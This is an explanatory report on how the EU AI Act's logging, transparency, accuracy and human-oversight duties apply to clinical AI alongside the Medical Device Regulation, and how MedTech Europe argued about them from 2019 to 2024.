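# MedTech Europe on the AI Act's human oversight, transparency and accuracy duties for clinical AI

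## Two sets of rules for one clinical AI product

Clinical AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to help diagnose, monitor or treat patients. Examples include programs that mark suspected tumours on mammograms and programs that warn hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. In the European Union, most such software must comply with both device law and the AI Act. Device law consists of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and, for laboratory tests, the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR), both of 2017. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a general law on artificial intelligence that the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. Since 2019, manufacturers, doctors, consumer groups and testing bodies have argued about how much AI rules should add to device law, and whether duties on human oversight, transparency, accuracy and record-keeping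 would protect patients or hinder their treatment.

MedTech Europe, the Brussels-based trade association for makers of medical devices, diagnostics and digital health products, has put the manufacturers' case. According to its *About us*, two older bodies, EDMA for the diagnostics industry and Eucomed for devices, formed it as an alliance in October 2012. Its members include large multinational manufacturers, national trade associations and pan-European product associations. It says it represents some 38,000 businesses, in a market it estimates at roughly €170 billion for 2024.

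### How device law works

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the MDR, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction, monitoring or treatment. This "intended purpose" is determined by what the manufacturer says in the label, the instructions for use, the clinical evaluation and even sales material. For example, an image-sorting program sold to radiology departments as an office tool is not a medical device, but it becomes one if the company's brochure claims that it can find cancers.

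The intended purpose then largely determines the risk class. The MDR has four classes, rising from I through IIa and IIb to III, and the IVDR has four, rising from A to D. For most class I devices, the manufacturer assesses the product itself and declares that it complies. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products before sale. With few exceptions, laboratory tests need one only from class B upwards.

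Devices of every class must meet the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the regulation. The first requires a device to perform as its manufacturer intends, suit its purpose in normal use, and be safe and effective, with any remaining risks acceptable when weighed against the benefits. Because the list covers bandages and pacemakers as well as software, much of it is general, and manufacturers usually turn to technical standards for the detail.

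The evidence comes from the clinical evaluation, a planned, continuing process in which the manufacturer gathers and assesses clinical data to verify that the device is safe, performs as intended and benefits patients. The MDR defines clinical benefit as a positive effect on a person's health, patient management or public health. When the benefit is to an individual, the manufacturer must express it as a measurable outcome that matters to patients, such as one related to diagnosis. For the mammogram program, this suggests data on how well it finds cancers in the women it is meant for. The IVDR's counterpart is the performance evaluation.

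If a device's class requires a notified body, that body examines the manufacturer's quality management system and technical documentation, including the clinical evidence. The body issues a certificate if the device passes, and the manufacturer may then affix the CE mark and sell the device throughout the EU. This procedure is called conformity assessment.

After selling a device, the manufacturer must run a post-market surveillance system. It must actively collect experience with the device, without waiting for complaints, and correct any problems. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities. A malfunction can count as a serious incident if it might have led to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health, even if it did not.

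### How a device becomes a high-risk AI system

The AI Act reserves its strictest product requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, and medical devices fall into that category under Article 6(1). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, gives the article's two conditions. First, the AI system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, which include medical device law. Second, that law must require a third party to assess the product before sale.

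The second condition makes the AI Act depend on a product's risk classification under device law, with no separate assessment of how dangerous the AI is. If a diagnostic program is itself the device and needs assessment by a notified body, it is high-risk.

Under the MDR, classification Rule 11 usually determines whether software needs assessment by a notified body. Software that supplies information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions starts in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes also starts in IIa, but moves up to IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

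Very little diagnostic software is left over. Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* explains that the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which issues EU-level guidance on device law, limits the monitoring limb to software meant only for monitoring, because in most cases the information feeds a diagnostic or treatment decision and so falls under the first limb. According to RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR IVDR new guidance*, the group grades that information by its significance for the decision together with the patient's condition, and one of its worked examples, software for cancer diagnosis, is in class III.

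So a program that contributes to a diagnosis will almost always need a notified body and, if it uses AI, will therefore almost always be high-risk. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the joint official guidance on the two laws, notes that high-risk status under the AI Act does not in turn change a product's class under device law.

When AI is one part of a larger machine, it also matters whether that part is a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the term in July 2026. An AI function no longer qualifies if it serves only convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation and has no bearing on safety. A function whose failure would endanger health still qualifies, whatever its maker calls it. A feature that controls a scanner's radiation dose would therefore be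 a safety component, while one that helps staff book slots on the scanner probably would not. The narrower definition does not affect software that is itself the device, as much diagnostic AI is.

Annex I of the Act has two sections, and much of the later dispute is about the difference between them. The high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, in addition to those laws' own requirements. For products covered by the laws in Section B, such as aircraft, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the high-risk requirements are imposed on manufacturers through the sector's own legislation. The MDR and IVDR are in Section A, but a proposal from the European Commission (2025) would move them to Section B.

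The European Union explained in the recitals to the 2026 amendment why it has both sets of requirements. The AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and opacity, so in the legislators' view it complements product law without duplicating it.

### What the AI Act requires of the manufacturer

The Act calls the manufacturer the "provider" and the hospital or practice that uses the system the "deployer". Their duties for devices apply from 2 August 2028, after a postponement in July 2026.

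Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to log events automatically over its whole lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification, helping the manufacturer monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in operation. The article lists minimum entries, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification systems, so device makers have to work out for themselves which events are relevant.

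Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The manufacturer will normally hold the logs if the mammogram program runs on its servers, but the hospital may hold them if the program runs inside the hospital's own network. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for the hospital.

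Transparency, in Article 13, has a practical meaning. The provider must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The Act does not demand that anyone be able to trace how a neural network reached a given result. It does demand instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear, and it lists what they must contain. Besides the provider's identity and the intended purpose, the list includes:

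- the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where applicable, the system's technical ability to supply information that helps explain its output, and information that helps deployers interpret it;
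- when appropriate, performance for specific groups of people, specifications for the input data, and relevant information about the training, validation and testing data;
- changes to the system that the provider had already planned at the first conformity assessment;
- the human oversight measures;
- the computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance that the system needs, and, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

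A manufacturer must always state accuracy. It must state accuracy separately for a particular group, such as women with dense breast tissue, only "when appropriate", and the article does not define that phrase.

Under Article 14, human oversight is first of all a design duty. The provider must build the system, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the other requirements have been applied. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

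Paragraph 4 sets out what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations properly and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, especially where the system informs decisions that people take;
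- (c) interpret the output correctly, taking account of the interpretation tools and methods available;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For the mammogram program, a radiologist could exercise the first four of these at an ordinary workstation. Item (e) matters little for software that only marks an image, and far more for a device that acts on the patient by itself. The paragraph does not require a clinician to approve each output before it takes effect. Paragraph 5 of the article does require two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, but that rule covers remote biometric identification and does not apply to medical devices as such.

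Article 15 requires a system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The Act gives no figures. It leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and it requires providers to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Robustness means being as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. Backup and fail-safe plans are among the ways to achieve it. Providers of systems that keep learning after sale must reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as inputs and shape later results. On cybersecurity, the article lists attacks specific to AI, including tampering with training data ("data poisoning") and inputs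 crafted to make a model err ("adversarial examples"), both of which a conventional list of software threats could easily miss.

### What falls to the hospital

Article 26 gives the hospital, as deployer, its own duties. It must take measures to ensure that staff use the system according to the instructions, and it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It can decide how to organise its staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures the manufacturer has indicated. Where the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose.

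The hospital must also monitor the system in operation. If it has reason to think that using the system according to the instructions may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. As an employer, it must also inform affected workers and their representatives before bringing in a system.

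Article 26 has two gaps that matter for patients. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them applies only to the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk applications, so it does not cover a device that is high-risk solely through Article 6(1). The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use. Device law expressly includes lay people as "users", so a patient who runs a diagnostic app at home is a user under that law but has none of the duties in Article 26. The safeguards then have to come from the manufacturer's design and instructions.

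### One set of documents for both laws

The Act lets a manufacturer in this position avoid preparing much of its paperwork twice. Under Article 8(2), it may integrate the testing and reporting processes, information and documentation that the Act requires into those it already maintains under device law. Article 9(10) lets it combine AI risk management with its existing risk procedures, and Article 17(3) lets it do the same with quality management. For technical documentation, Article 11(2) requires a single set.

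Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, the manufacturer follows the conformity assessment procedure in device law, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. A notified body for devices may assess compliance with both laws if an authority has already checked it against some of the AI Act's criteria on independence and expertise. The notified body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

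None of this reduces what the product has to achieve. Article 8(2) makes the provider responsible for full compliance with every applicable law, and the choice it offers concerns only processes and documents. The manufacturer has to add any log, accuracy statement or means of override that the Act requires but device law does not. The Commission must publish guidelines on applying Article 8(2) by 1 August 2027, a year before the duties take effect for devices.

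## The claim that device law already covers transparency, accuracy and records, 2019 to 2024

MedTech Europe began making its case before the AI Act existed. In April 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and the association replied that November. MedTech Europe's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) in healthcare* (2019) gives the simplest version of the argument, which is that medical AI generally counts as software under the MDR and IVDR, so manufacturers already have to show that it is safe and performs as intended. They also have established technical standards to work from, such as IEC 62304 on the software life cycle and ISO 14971 on risk management.

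MedTech Europe also conceded in the paper that no standard existed for auditing AI systems that evolve, and that companies used anything from general risk assessment to dedicated AI audit programmes. It supported new international guidance on biased data, the robustness of algorithms, and monitoring and feedback. In a footnote, it limited its claim that existing law covered AI, saying that the MDR and IVDR "would not apply" if an AI system changes its own performance and safety in use without the manufacturer's explicit involvement.

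By September 2020 the Commission was weighing up a new law, and MedTech Europe (2020) asked it to exclude medical devices explicitly from any general AI legislation. If lawmakers found a real gap, they should fill it within device law. The association then went through the Commission's concerns and matched them to existing rules:

- **Transparency and traceability:** manufacturers must keep detailed technical documentation and label their devices.
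- **Interpretability, or the "black box" problem:** manufacturers must test whether people can use a device properly, and IEC 62366 is the reference standard for such usability testing.
- **Risk:** manufacturers must manage risks before and after launch, typically under ISO 14971.
- **Performance:** the clinical evaluation, or the performance evaluation for laboratory tests, requires the manufacturer to understand and validate how the AI performs.
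- **Changes after sale:** manufacturers must assess how any change affects safety, and this "also applies to continuous learning" software.

The last item is consistent with the 2019 footnote if the manufacturer reviews each change before it takes effect, but not if the software updates itself.

The match for transparency is weaker than it looks, because Article 13 of the AI Act covers the information given to the hospital. That information is the label and the instructions for use, while notified bodies and authorities examine the technical documentation. The match for interpretability is closer than it appears, because Article 13 does not require an explanation of why a neural network marked a particular shadow on a mammogram. Usability testing cannot provide that explanation, but it can show that radiologists misread the program's score, for example by taking a ranking for a probability.

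### From "already covered" to "similar but different"

The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 covered medical devices. That August, MedTech Europe (2021) described the proposed duties as "thematically similar" to those in device law but different in their details. In 2020 the association had argued mainly that device law already covered the risks, while also warning that a new law could duplicate or conflict with it. In its 2021 response it concentrated on that warning, and said that two differently worded sets of rules on the same subjects would be hard to interpret together. It feared that manufacturers would have to go through two notified bodies and keep two sets of technical documentation, and that patients would wait longer for new products.

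The argument about duplication is stronger, since two sets of rules can be costly even if each rule is sensible. But the 2021 version also contains a concession, because if the details differ, the AI Act adds something, and the question becomes whether the additions are worth having.

In December 2022, MedTech Europe still maintained that device law was enough, writing in its key messages that device law "provides tailored safety, transparency and explainability requirements" (MedTech Europe, 2022). Annex I of the MDR does not mention explainability, so the claim has to rest on general duties about safe use and information for users.

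After the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, MedTech Europe returned to the subject of documents in its *Medical technology industry perspective on the final AI Act* (2024). It said the documentation that device law requires "covers the AI Act requirements", giving as examples the intended purpose, a detailed description, the instructions for use, design specifications, validation and testing, and the risk management system. It asked the Commission to confirm that one technical file would do for both laws, and to clarify how far compliance with device law would count as compliance with the AI Act. Article 11(2) already provides for a single file, so the first request was modest. The answer to the second depends on whether the contents required by the two laws match.

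### Three objections to the 2022 draft

In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, agreed on its version of the Act. MedTech Europe responded with more technical objections, three of which concerned testing, risk and documentation.

The draft AI Act set quality requirements for the data used to train, validate and test a system. MedTech Europe rightly pointed out that robustness tests need poor data or deliberate errors. For example, a developer who wants to know how a mammogram program copes with blurred or badly positioned images has to test it on such images. The adopted Act leaves room for this, since it requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's purpose. In March 2024 MedTech Europe welcomed the revised data rules as closer to the technical realities of training and validation.

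The association also objected to a duty to reduce risks "as far as possible", arguing that it would make certain devices ineffective. A mammogram program, for example, could avoid missing cancers by marking every shadow, but it would then be useless. Device law uses the same phrase, and in 2020 MedTech Europe had cited it without complaint as evidence of how strict device law is. But point 2 of the MDR's Annex I defines the phrase as reducing risks "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". That definition covers only "the requirement in this Annex", so it would not carry over into the AI Act.

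The objection therefore had a sound legal basis, but a one-sentence definition would have resolved it. It supports better drafting, but gives little reason to keep devices out of the Act. Article 15 of the adopted text still uses "as far as possible" without the MDR's qualification, in requiring developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops.

The third objection was to Annex IV, the Act's list of what technical documentation must contain. MedTech Europe said that some items were irrelevant to an assessor, that the list omitted important information, and that some of its terms were unusual in software development. It did not identify the items, so the complaint is hard to judge. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the March 2024 claim that device documentation covers the Act's requirements, because manufacturers would have had little reason to call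 items irrelevant if their files already contained them. However, the text of the Act changed between the two statements.

### The two laws applied to a mammogram program

The example is again the mammogram program, which here gives each suspected tumour a score. The comparison below is between Articles 12, 13 and 15 of the AI Act and the 2017 text of Annex I of the MDR. "Similar" means that Annex I covers the subject in more general terms or only in part.

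| AI Act duty | Nearest text in MDR Annex I | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic event logs (Art. 12) | None | Absent |
| Provider's identity and intended purpose in the instructions (Art. 13) | Points 23.4(a) and (b) | Same |
| Known risks to health and safety in the instructions (Art. 13) | Points 23.4(g) and (s): residual risks, warnings, limitations | Same |
| Known risks to fundamental rights in the instructions (Art. 13) | None | Absent |
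| Information that helps users interpret the output (Art. 13) | Point 5: reducing use error; point 22.2: interpretation of results, for lay users only | Similar |
| Specifications for input data, when appropriate (Art. 13) | Points 23.4(h) and (q): specifications the user needs, restrictions on combining devices | Similar |
| Performance for specific groups, when appropriate (Art. 13) | None; point 23.4(b) covers only the identity of the patient groups | Absent |
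| Information about training and test data, when appropriate (Art. 13) | None | Absent |
| Changes planned at the first assessment (Art. 13) | None | Absent |
| Computing resources and maintenance (Art. 13) | Points 17.4 and 23.4(k) | Same |
| An appropriate level of accuracy (Art. 15) | Point 15.1: sufficient accuracy, precision and stability | Same |
| Accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions (Arts. 13 and 15) | Point 15.1: limits of accuracy; point 23.4(e): performance characteristics | Similar |
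| Consistent performance over the lifecycle (Art. 15) | Points 6 and 17.1 | Similar |
| Resilience to errors and faults (Art. 15) | Points 14.2(d) and 17.1 | Similar |
| Control of feedback loops in systems that keep learning (Art. 15) | None | Absent |
| Cybersecurity, including attacks specific to AI (Art. 15) | Points 17.2, 17.4 and 18.8: information security, unauthorised access | Similar |

The closest matches are duties that would make sense for almost any product, such as stating its purpose and what can go wrong. Most of the missing items concern software trained on data.

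Manufacturers can reasonably reply that Annex I is general by design, and that point 17.2 requires them to develop software "in accordance with the state of the art". If good practice for mammogram software includes checking how it performs in women with dense breasts, a notified body can ask for the results under that clause. But the clause does not oblige every notified body to ask, or require manufacturers to give hospitals the results. Device law also lets makers of class I and IIa devices leave out instructions for use if people can use the device safely without them. The AI Act has no such exception for high-risk systems, though this matters little for mammogram software, which radiologists could hardly use safely without instructions.

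### Event logs

Suppose a woman has a clear screening result and learns ten months later that she has breast cancer. The hospital wants to know which version of the program analysed her images, what score it gave, and whether it was working properly. Device law requires the manufacturer to keep a detailed file on how it designed and tested the program, and to run a surveillance system that collects reports of problems. Neither has to include a record of what the program did when it analysed her images. The manufacturer may well have kept one anyway, to find software faults or investigate security breaches, but Annex I does not require it.

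Article 12 of the AI Act requires a logging capability. MDCG 2025-6, the official guidance on the two laws, distinguishes two kinds of traceability. Device law covers tracing the product through the supply chain and over its life, using a unique device identifier, registration and surveillance after sale. The AI Act adds tracing of how the system functions. In 2020, MedTech Europe cited technical documentation as the answer on traceability, but that documentation concerns the device's design and manufacture and has no equivalent of the logs. According to the guidance, logs can also help manufacturers detect bias that their tests before sale missed.

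The logs' value to the hospital is less certain, because Article 12 sets out the purposes of logging but no minimum entries for medical devices. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, describes current logs as typically covering inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors. It argues that these are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from how they divide the work. In the example, a typical log could show that the program gave the image a high score but not whether the radiologist ever looked at it.

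### Accuracy figures

Point 15.1 of Annex I to the Medical Device Regulation requires a diagnostic device to be accurate enough for its purpose, and requires its manufacturer to indicate "the limits of accuracy". Point 23.4(e) requires the instructions to give the device's performance characteristics. Neither point specifies which measures to use. Article 15 of the AI Act requires the instructions to declare both the levels of accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics".

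The choice of metric matters in screening because most people are healthy, so a useless program can have a higher overall accuracy than a useful one. If 10,000 women attend and 60 have cancer, a program that never marks anything is right about 9,940 women. Its accuracy is 99.4%, but it misses every cancer. A program with a sensitivity of 90% (the share of cancers it marks) and a specificity of 95% (the share of healthy women it leaves unmarked) finds 54 of the 60 cancers. It also marks 497 healthy women, which lowers its overall accuracy to about 95%.

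Even so, the AI Act probably adds little here in practice, because it lets the manufacturer choose the "relevant" metrics. A company that has done a proper clinical evaluation of a mammogram program will have sensitivity and specificity figures, and it is hard to see how it could describe the program's performance characteristics without them. The difference is that the AI Act makes the metric an explicit part of the declaration.

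The AI Act adds even less for laboratory tests, because the IVDR's *General Safety and Performance Requirements* already name measures including analytical sensitivity, analytical specificity, trueness, precision and accuracy. MedTech Europe represents makers of both laboratory tests and imaging software and usually argues for them together, but its claim about the accuracy duty is noticeably stronger for the test makers.

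Unlike Article 15, device law also requires the clinical evaluation to support a benefit to patients. Accuracy is a property of the output, so a program could do well on it by finding tiny abnormalities that would never have harmed anyone, while giving women nothing but extra biopsies. MDCG 2025-6 notes that the AI Act does not explicitly use the term "clinical evaluation", and relies on device law for evidence of clinical benefit. On this point, MedTech Europe is right that the older rules are more demanding.

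The position on patient groups is more mixed. Under the same guidance, manufacturers are expected to use data that represent patients' age, sex, ethnicity and medical condition, and to identify groups for which the model may underperform, as a fundamental part of the clinical evaluation. A manufacturer that follows the guidance will know whether its program does worse in some women. But only the AI Act expressly requires the instructions to include this information, and only "when appropriate".

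### Changing inputs and feedback loops

Point 6 of Annex I requires a device to keep its performance over its lifetime when it is "subjected to the stresses" of normal use. That wording suits a hip implant better than a neural network, because software does not wear out but can perform worse when its surroundings change. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine that produces images with different contrast, a mammogram program may start to make more mistakes even though its code has not changed.

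Other parts of Annex I come closer. Point 17.1 requires software to be repeatable and reliable in its intended use, and point 14.2(d) covers harmful interactions between software and its IT environment. An assessor could reasonably apply both to the new X-ray machine. Article 15 is more direct because it covers errors and inconsistencies in the environment in which the system operates, but it is not fully precise either. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's robustness and cybersecurity provisions.

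Feedback loops are the clearest omission from Annex I after event logs. Suppose the mammogram program keeps learning from radiologists' final reports and tends to overlook a certain kind of faint tumour. The radiologists, who have come to trust it, look less carefully at images it has left unmarked and report some of these tumours as healthy tissue. Learning from those reports makes the program more likely to overlook such tumours, though its measured agreement with the radiologists may even improve.

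MedTech Europe answered in 2020 that manufacturers already have to assess changes and work out procedures for them with their notified bodies. This might catch the problem if the manufacturer checks each new version against something independent of the radiologists' reports, such as biopsy results, but Annex I does not require anyone to look for it. If the program updates itself without the manufacturer's involvement, the association itself thought in 2019 that device law would not apply at all.

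The gap is narrow, because the duty in Article 15 does not apply if the manufacturer freezes the program before selling it and releases new versions itself. For systems that learn in use, MDCG 2025-6 allows the manufacturer to specify planned changes at the first conformity assessment, so that they do not later count as substantial modifications.

### The official answer of June 2025

The Commission announced MDCG 2025-6 on 19 June 2025. The Medical Device Coordination Group and its counterpart for the AI Act, the Artificial Intelligence Board, had endorsed it. Both groups consist of member state representatives. The document is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the laws mean. The groups disagreed with MedTech Europe on the main point. They wrote that the MDR and IVDR address the risks of medical software but "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems",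 and that the AI Act complements them.

MDCG 2025-6 says the AI Act requires additional documentation on data governance, risk assessment and performance testing, and expands and reinforces the information duties in device law. It lists accuracy, robustness and transparency among the things manufacturers must now validate in addition to what device law requires. It identifies the main change to surveillance after sale as the need to detect interactions with other AI systems, where relevant. MedTech Europe had more success on procedure. The document confirmed the single set of technical documentation and "strongly encouraged" manufacturers to use the Act's option of combining procedures.

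In one place, the guidance appears to require more than the Act does. It says that manufacturers must ensure that deployers can understand the "logic, limitations, and behaviour" of a device's AI components. Article 13 requires deployers to be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, which a radiologist can do with a well-explained score and good data on its reliability. Understanding the logic of a large neural network is much harder, and even its developers may not manage it. A notified body that took the guidance literally could refuse a useful product for not meeting a requirement that isn't in the Act. MedTech Europe warned in 2021 of this sort of uncertainty about details.

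MedTech Europe had proposed in December 2022 that the AI Act treat a requirement as fulfilled to the extent that device law addresses it. This was a more careful position than asking for devices to be left out of the Act altogether. The maker of a mammogram program would not have to prove twice that it had stated the intended purpose, but it would still have to provide event logs. The proposal would be harder to apply where duties in the two laws are only similar. Manufacturers and notified bodies might well disagree about whether "limits of accuracy" addresses "accuracy metrics", or whether a rule about the stresses of normal use addresses a new X-ray machine.

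## The dispute over human oversight, 2019 to 2024

Human oversight was the hardest duty for MedTech Europe to claim that device law already covered. *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*, a 2026 analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, confirms that the MDR has no human oversight requirement. On Article 14, the association therefore argued less about duplication and more about whether oversight would help patients.

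MedTech Europe at first firmly supported human oversight. In its November 2019 paper, it wanted AI to inform health professionals and warned against letting people deflect their responsibility onto AI. It wrote that data sets "should always require human oversight" if the resulting decisions were to be fully informed and accurate. In September 2020, MedTech Europe (2020) simply referred the Commission back to that paper for its views on human oversight.

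By September 2022 the association was arguing that clinical AI gives advice and a professional decides. It was also making the separate argument that human intervention can itself harm patients.

### The professional's final say

The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) advised the two committees leading the Parliament's work on the AI Act. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022), JURI approved its opinion on 5 September 2022 by 17 votes to one. Among other things, the committee wanted oversight to take account of a system's specific risks, level of automation and context.

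Two weeks later, MedTech Europe (2022) fully supported these amendments. It said that AI in medical technology traditionally assists, for example by offering more accurate recommendations, and that the licensed professional in charge of the patient's care has "the final say" before anyone acts.

This describes the mammogram program well. The program marks a shadow, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back. A wrong mark cannot send her for a biopsy by itself, so there is good reason not to worry much about a stop button. The rest of Article 14 still matters, because if the radiologist is the main safeguard, the patient's safety depends on whether the radiologist can tell a good mark from a bad one.

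MedTech Europe used the word "traditionally" to describe how most products worked. The MDR does not require a professional to intervene between a device's output and the patient, and its classification rules expressly provide for closed-loop systems, which measure something in the patient's body and adjust the treatment themselves.

### When intervention can harm

In the same September statement, MedTech Europe said that human intervention could in certain circumstances impair a device and affect the patient's well-being. Its *Key messages on the proposal for a Regulation* warned that oversight "must not become undue human interference". The association wrote that too much oversight or intervention could upset the benefit-risk ratio that device law requires and make some devices malfunction.

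It did not say which devices, but automated insulin delivery is probably the best example for its case. For people with type 1 diabetes, who make little or no insulin, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose levels every few minutes and an algorithm adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. Many of these algorithms are conventional control software that may fall outside the AI Act's definition of AI. But the MDR puts closed-loop systems like these in class III, so one that did use AI would be high-risk under the Act.

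If the wearer presses a stop button and the pump stops delivering insulin, their glucose can rise steeply within hours, because pumps normally use only rapid-acting insulin and the body has no long-acting supply. Ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, may follow. Overriding the system is also risky, since a wearer who loses patience and adds a manual dose may get too much insulin if the algorithm has already increased the supply.

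Doing nothing can be just as dangerous. If the sensor reads too high, the algorithm will keep adding insulin the wearer doesn't need, and the resulting low glucose can cause confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness. The wearer must have some way to intervene.

A better design would switch off the automatic adjustments, sound an alarm and return the pump to a background dose that the wearer's clinic set in advance. If the wearer's glucose is already low, however, the pump should pause instead. The safe way to stop depends on the patient's condition at that moment, so the manufacturer has to work it out before selling the device.

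Image reading is very different. If the mammogram program starts marking every image, the radiologist can switch it off and read the images herself. The hospital loses time and may miss some cancers that the program would have found. An hour's pause does patients very little harm, but a long failure would be more harmful if the hospital had cut staff because of the program.

The argument about interference is therefore strong for devices that act continuously on the body and weak for software that gives advice. The argument about the final say is strong for advisory software but weak for devices such as insulin pumps, because no professional approves each dose and the person watching the pump is usually the patient, who has none of the hospital's duties under Article 26. MedTech Europe made both arguments for "AI-embedded medical technologies" in general, so its case looked broader than it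 was.

### The drafting demands of December 2022

On 7 December 2022, the day after the Council agreed its position on the Act, MedTech Europe set out how it wanted Article 14 to change.

MedTech Europe's main complaint was about when oversight had to happen. The Commission's draft required that people be able to oversee a system "during the period in which the AI system is in use". MedTech Europe pointed out that this could mean the device's whole lifetime or only the moments when someone is using it. It said some manufacturers might be unable to provide effective oversight under the narrower reading, and asked the legislators to allow continuous, intermittent or retrospective oversight.

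The ambiguity was real, and requiring constant watching would be absurd for some products. A laboratory analyser might classify blood samples overnight, with a specialist checking the batch in the morning before any result goes to a doctor. That oversight is retrospective, but it still comes before any decision about a patient. For the insulin pump, a clinic's review of last month's data may improve the settings, but it comes too late to prevent an overdose during that month. A general right to choose retrospective oversight would therefore have fitted badly with the article's aim of preventing or minimising risks.

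The complaint also slightly misdescribed the duty, since the hospital, and not the manufacturer, assigns the people who watch a device in use. (The German Medical Association (2026) later pointed to this hospital duty when it doubted that a plan to move AI rules into device law would protect patients equally well.)

MedTech Europe also demanded that human intervention apply only where people could intervene safely, so that the system came to a "safe stop". JURI had already proposed something similar in its opinion, published by the European Parliament (2022), which required the stop procedure to halt the system in a safe state. JURI added an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks or "negatively impact the performance", judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art.

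The part about risk was sensible, but the part about performance could have made the rule ineffective. A manufacturer whose program outperformed the average clinician could have claimed that almost any interruption would lower performance, and then left out the means to interrupt it. But people need to interrupt a system mainly when it is not performing as usual.

### The joint statement of June 2023

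MedTech Europe then signed a letter with COCIR, another European trade body, and 11 other health organisations, according to Medtech Insight's *What Changes To The AI Act Would Benefit Medtech Most?* In the *Stakeholder joint statement on access to innovative healthcare*, dated 14 June 2023, the signatories described themselves as representatives of the healthcare sector, from manufacturers to health professionals and patient groups.

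MedTech Europe backed JURI's wording on Article 14 and did not want an "absolute requirement", such as a stop button, to interfere with patient safety. It did not oppose oversight itself, but wanted the people responsible for it to have enough understanding of AI, support and authority to do the job.

The signatories went too far on two points. On one, they wrote that "according to the MDR/IVDR" excessive human interference could worsen a device's benefit-risk ratio. Those laws require an acceptable ratio but contain nothing about human interference with AI, so this was the signatories' own inference, though a reasonable one for insulin pumps.

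The Commission's 2021 draft required that overseers be able, as appropriate to the circumstances, to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button "or a similar procedure". The rule was therefore not absolute, and a manufacturer could already have argued for something other than a button. The draft's real fault was that it did not require the device to be safe once it had stopped.

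### What the legislators changed

Readers can check each demand against the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026.

| Subject | Commission's draft, 2021 | Adopted text | Was the demand met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system | A stop button or similar procedure | The same, but the system must halt "in a safe state" | Yes |
| Exception where intervention would do harm | None | None | No |
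| Fitting oversight to the product | "As appropriate to the circumstances" | Measures must match the risks, autonomy and context of use; abilities "as appropriate and proportionate" | Yes |
| When oversight takes place | While the system is in use | The same | No |
| Continuous, intermittent or retrospective oversight | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No |
| What overseers must understand | "Fully understand" capacities and limitations | "Properly understand" the relevant ones | Mostly; JURI had proposed "sufficiently" |

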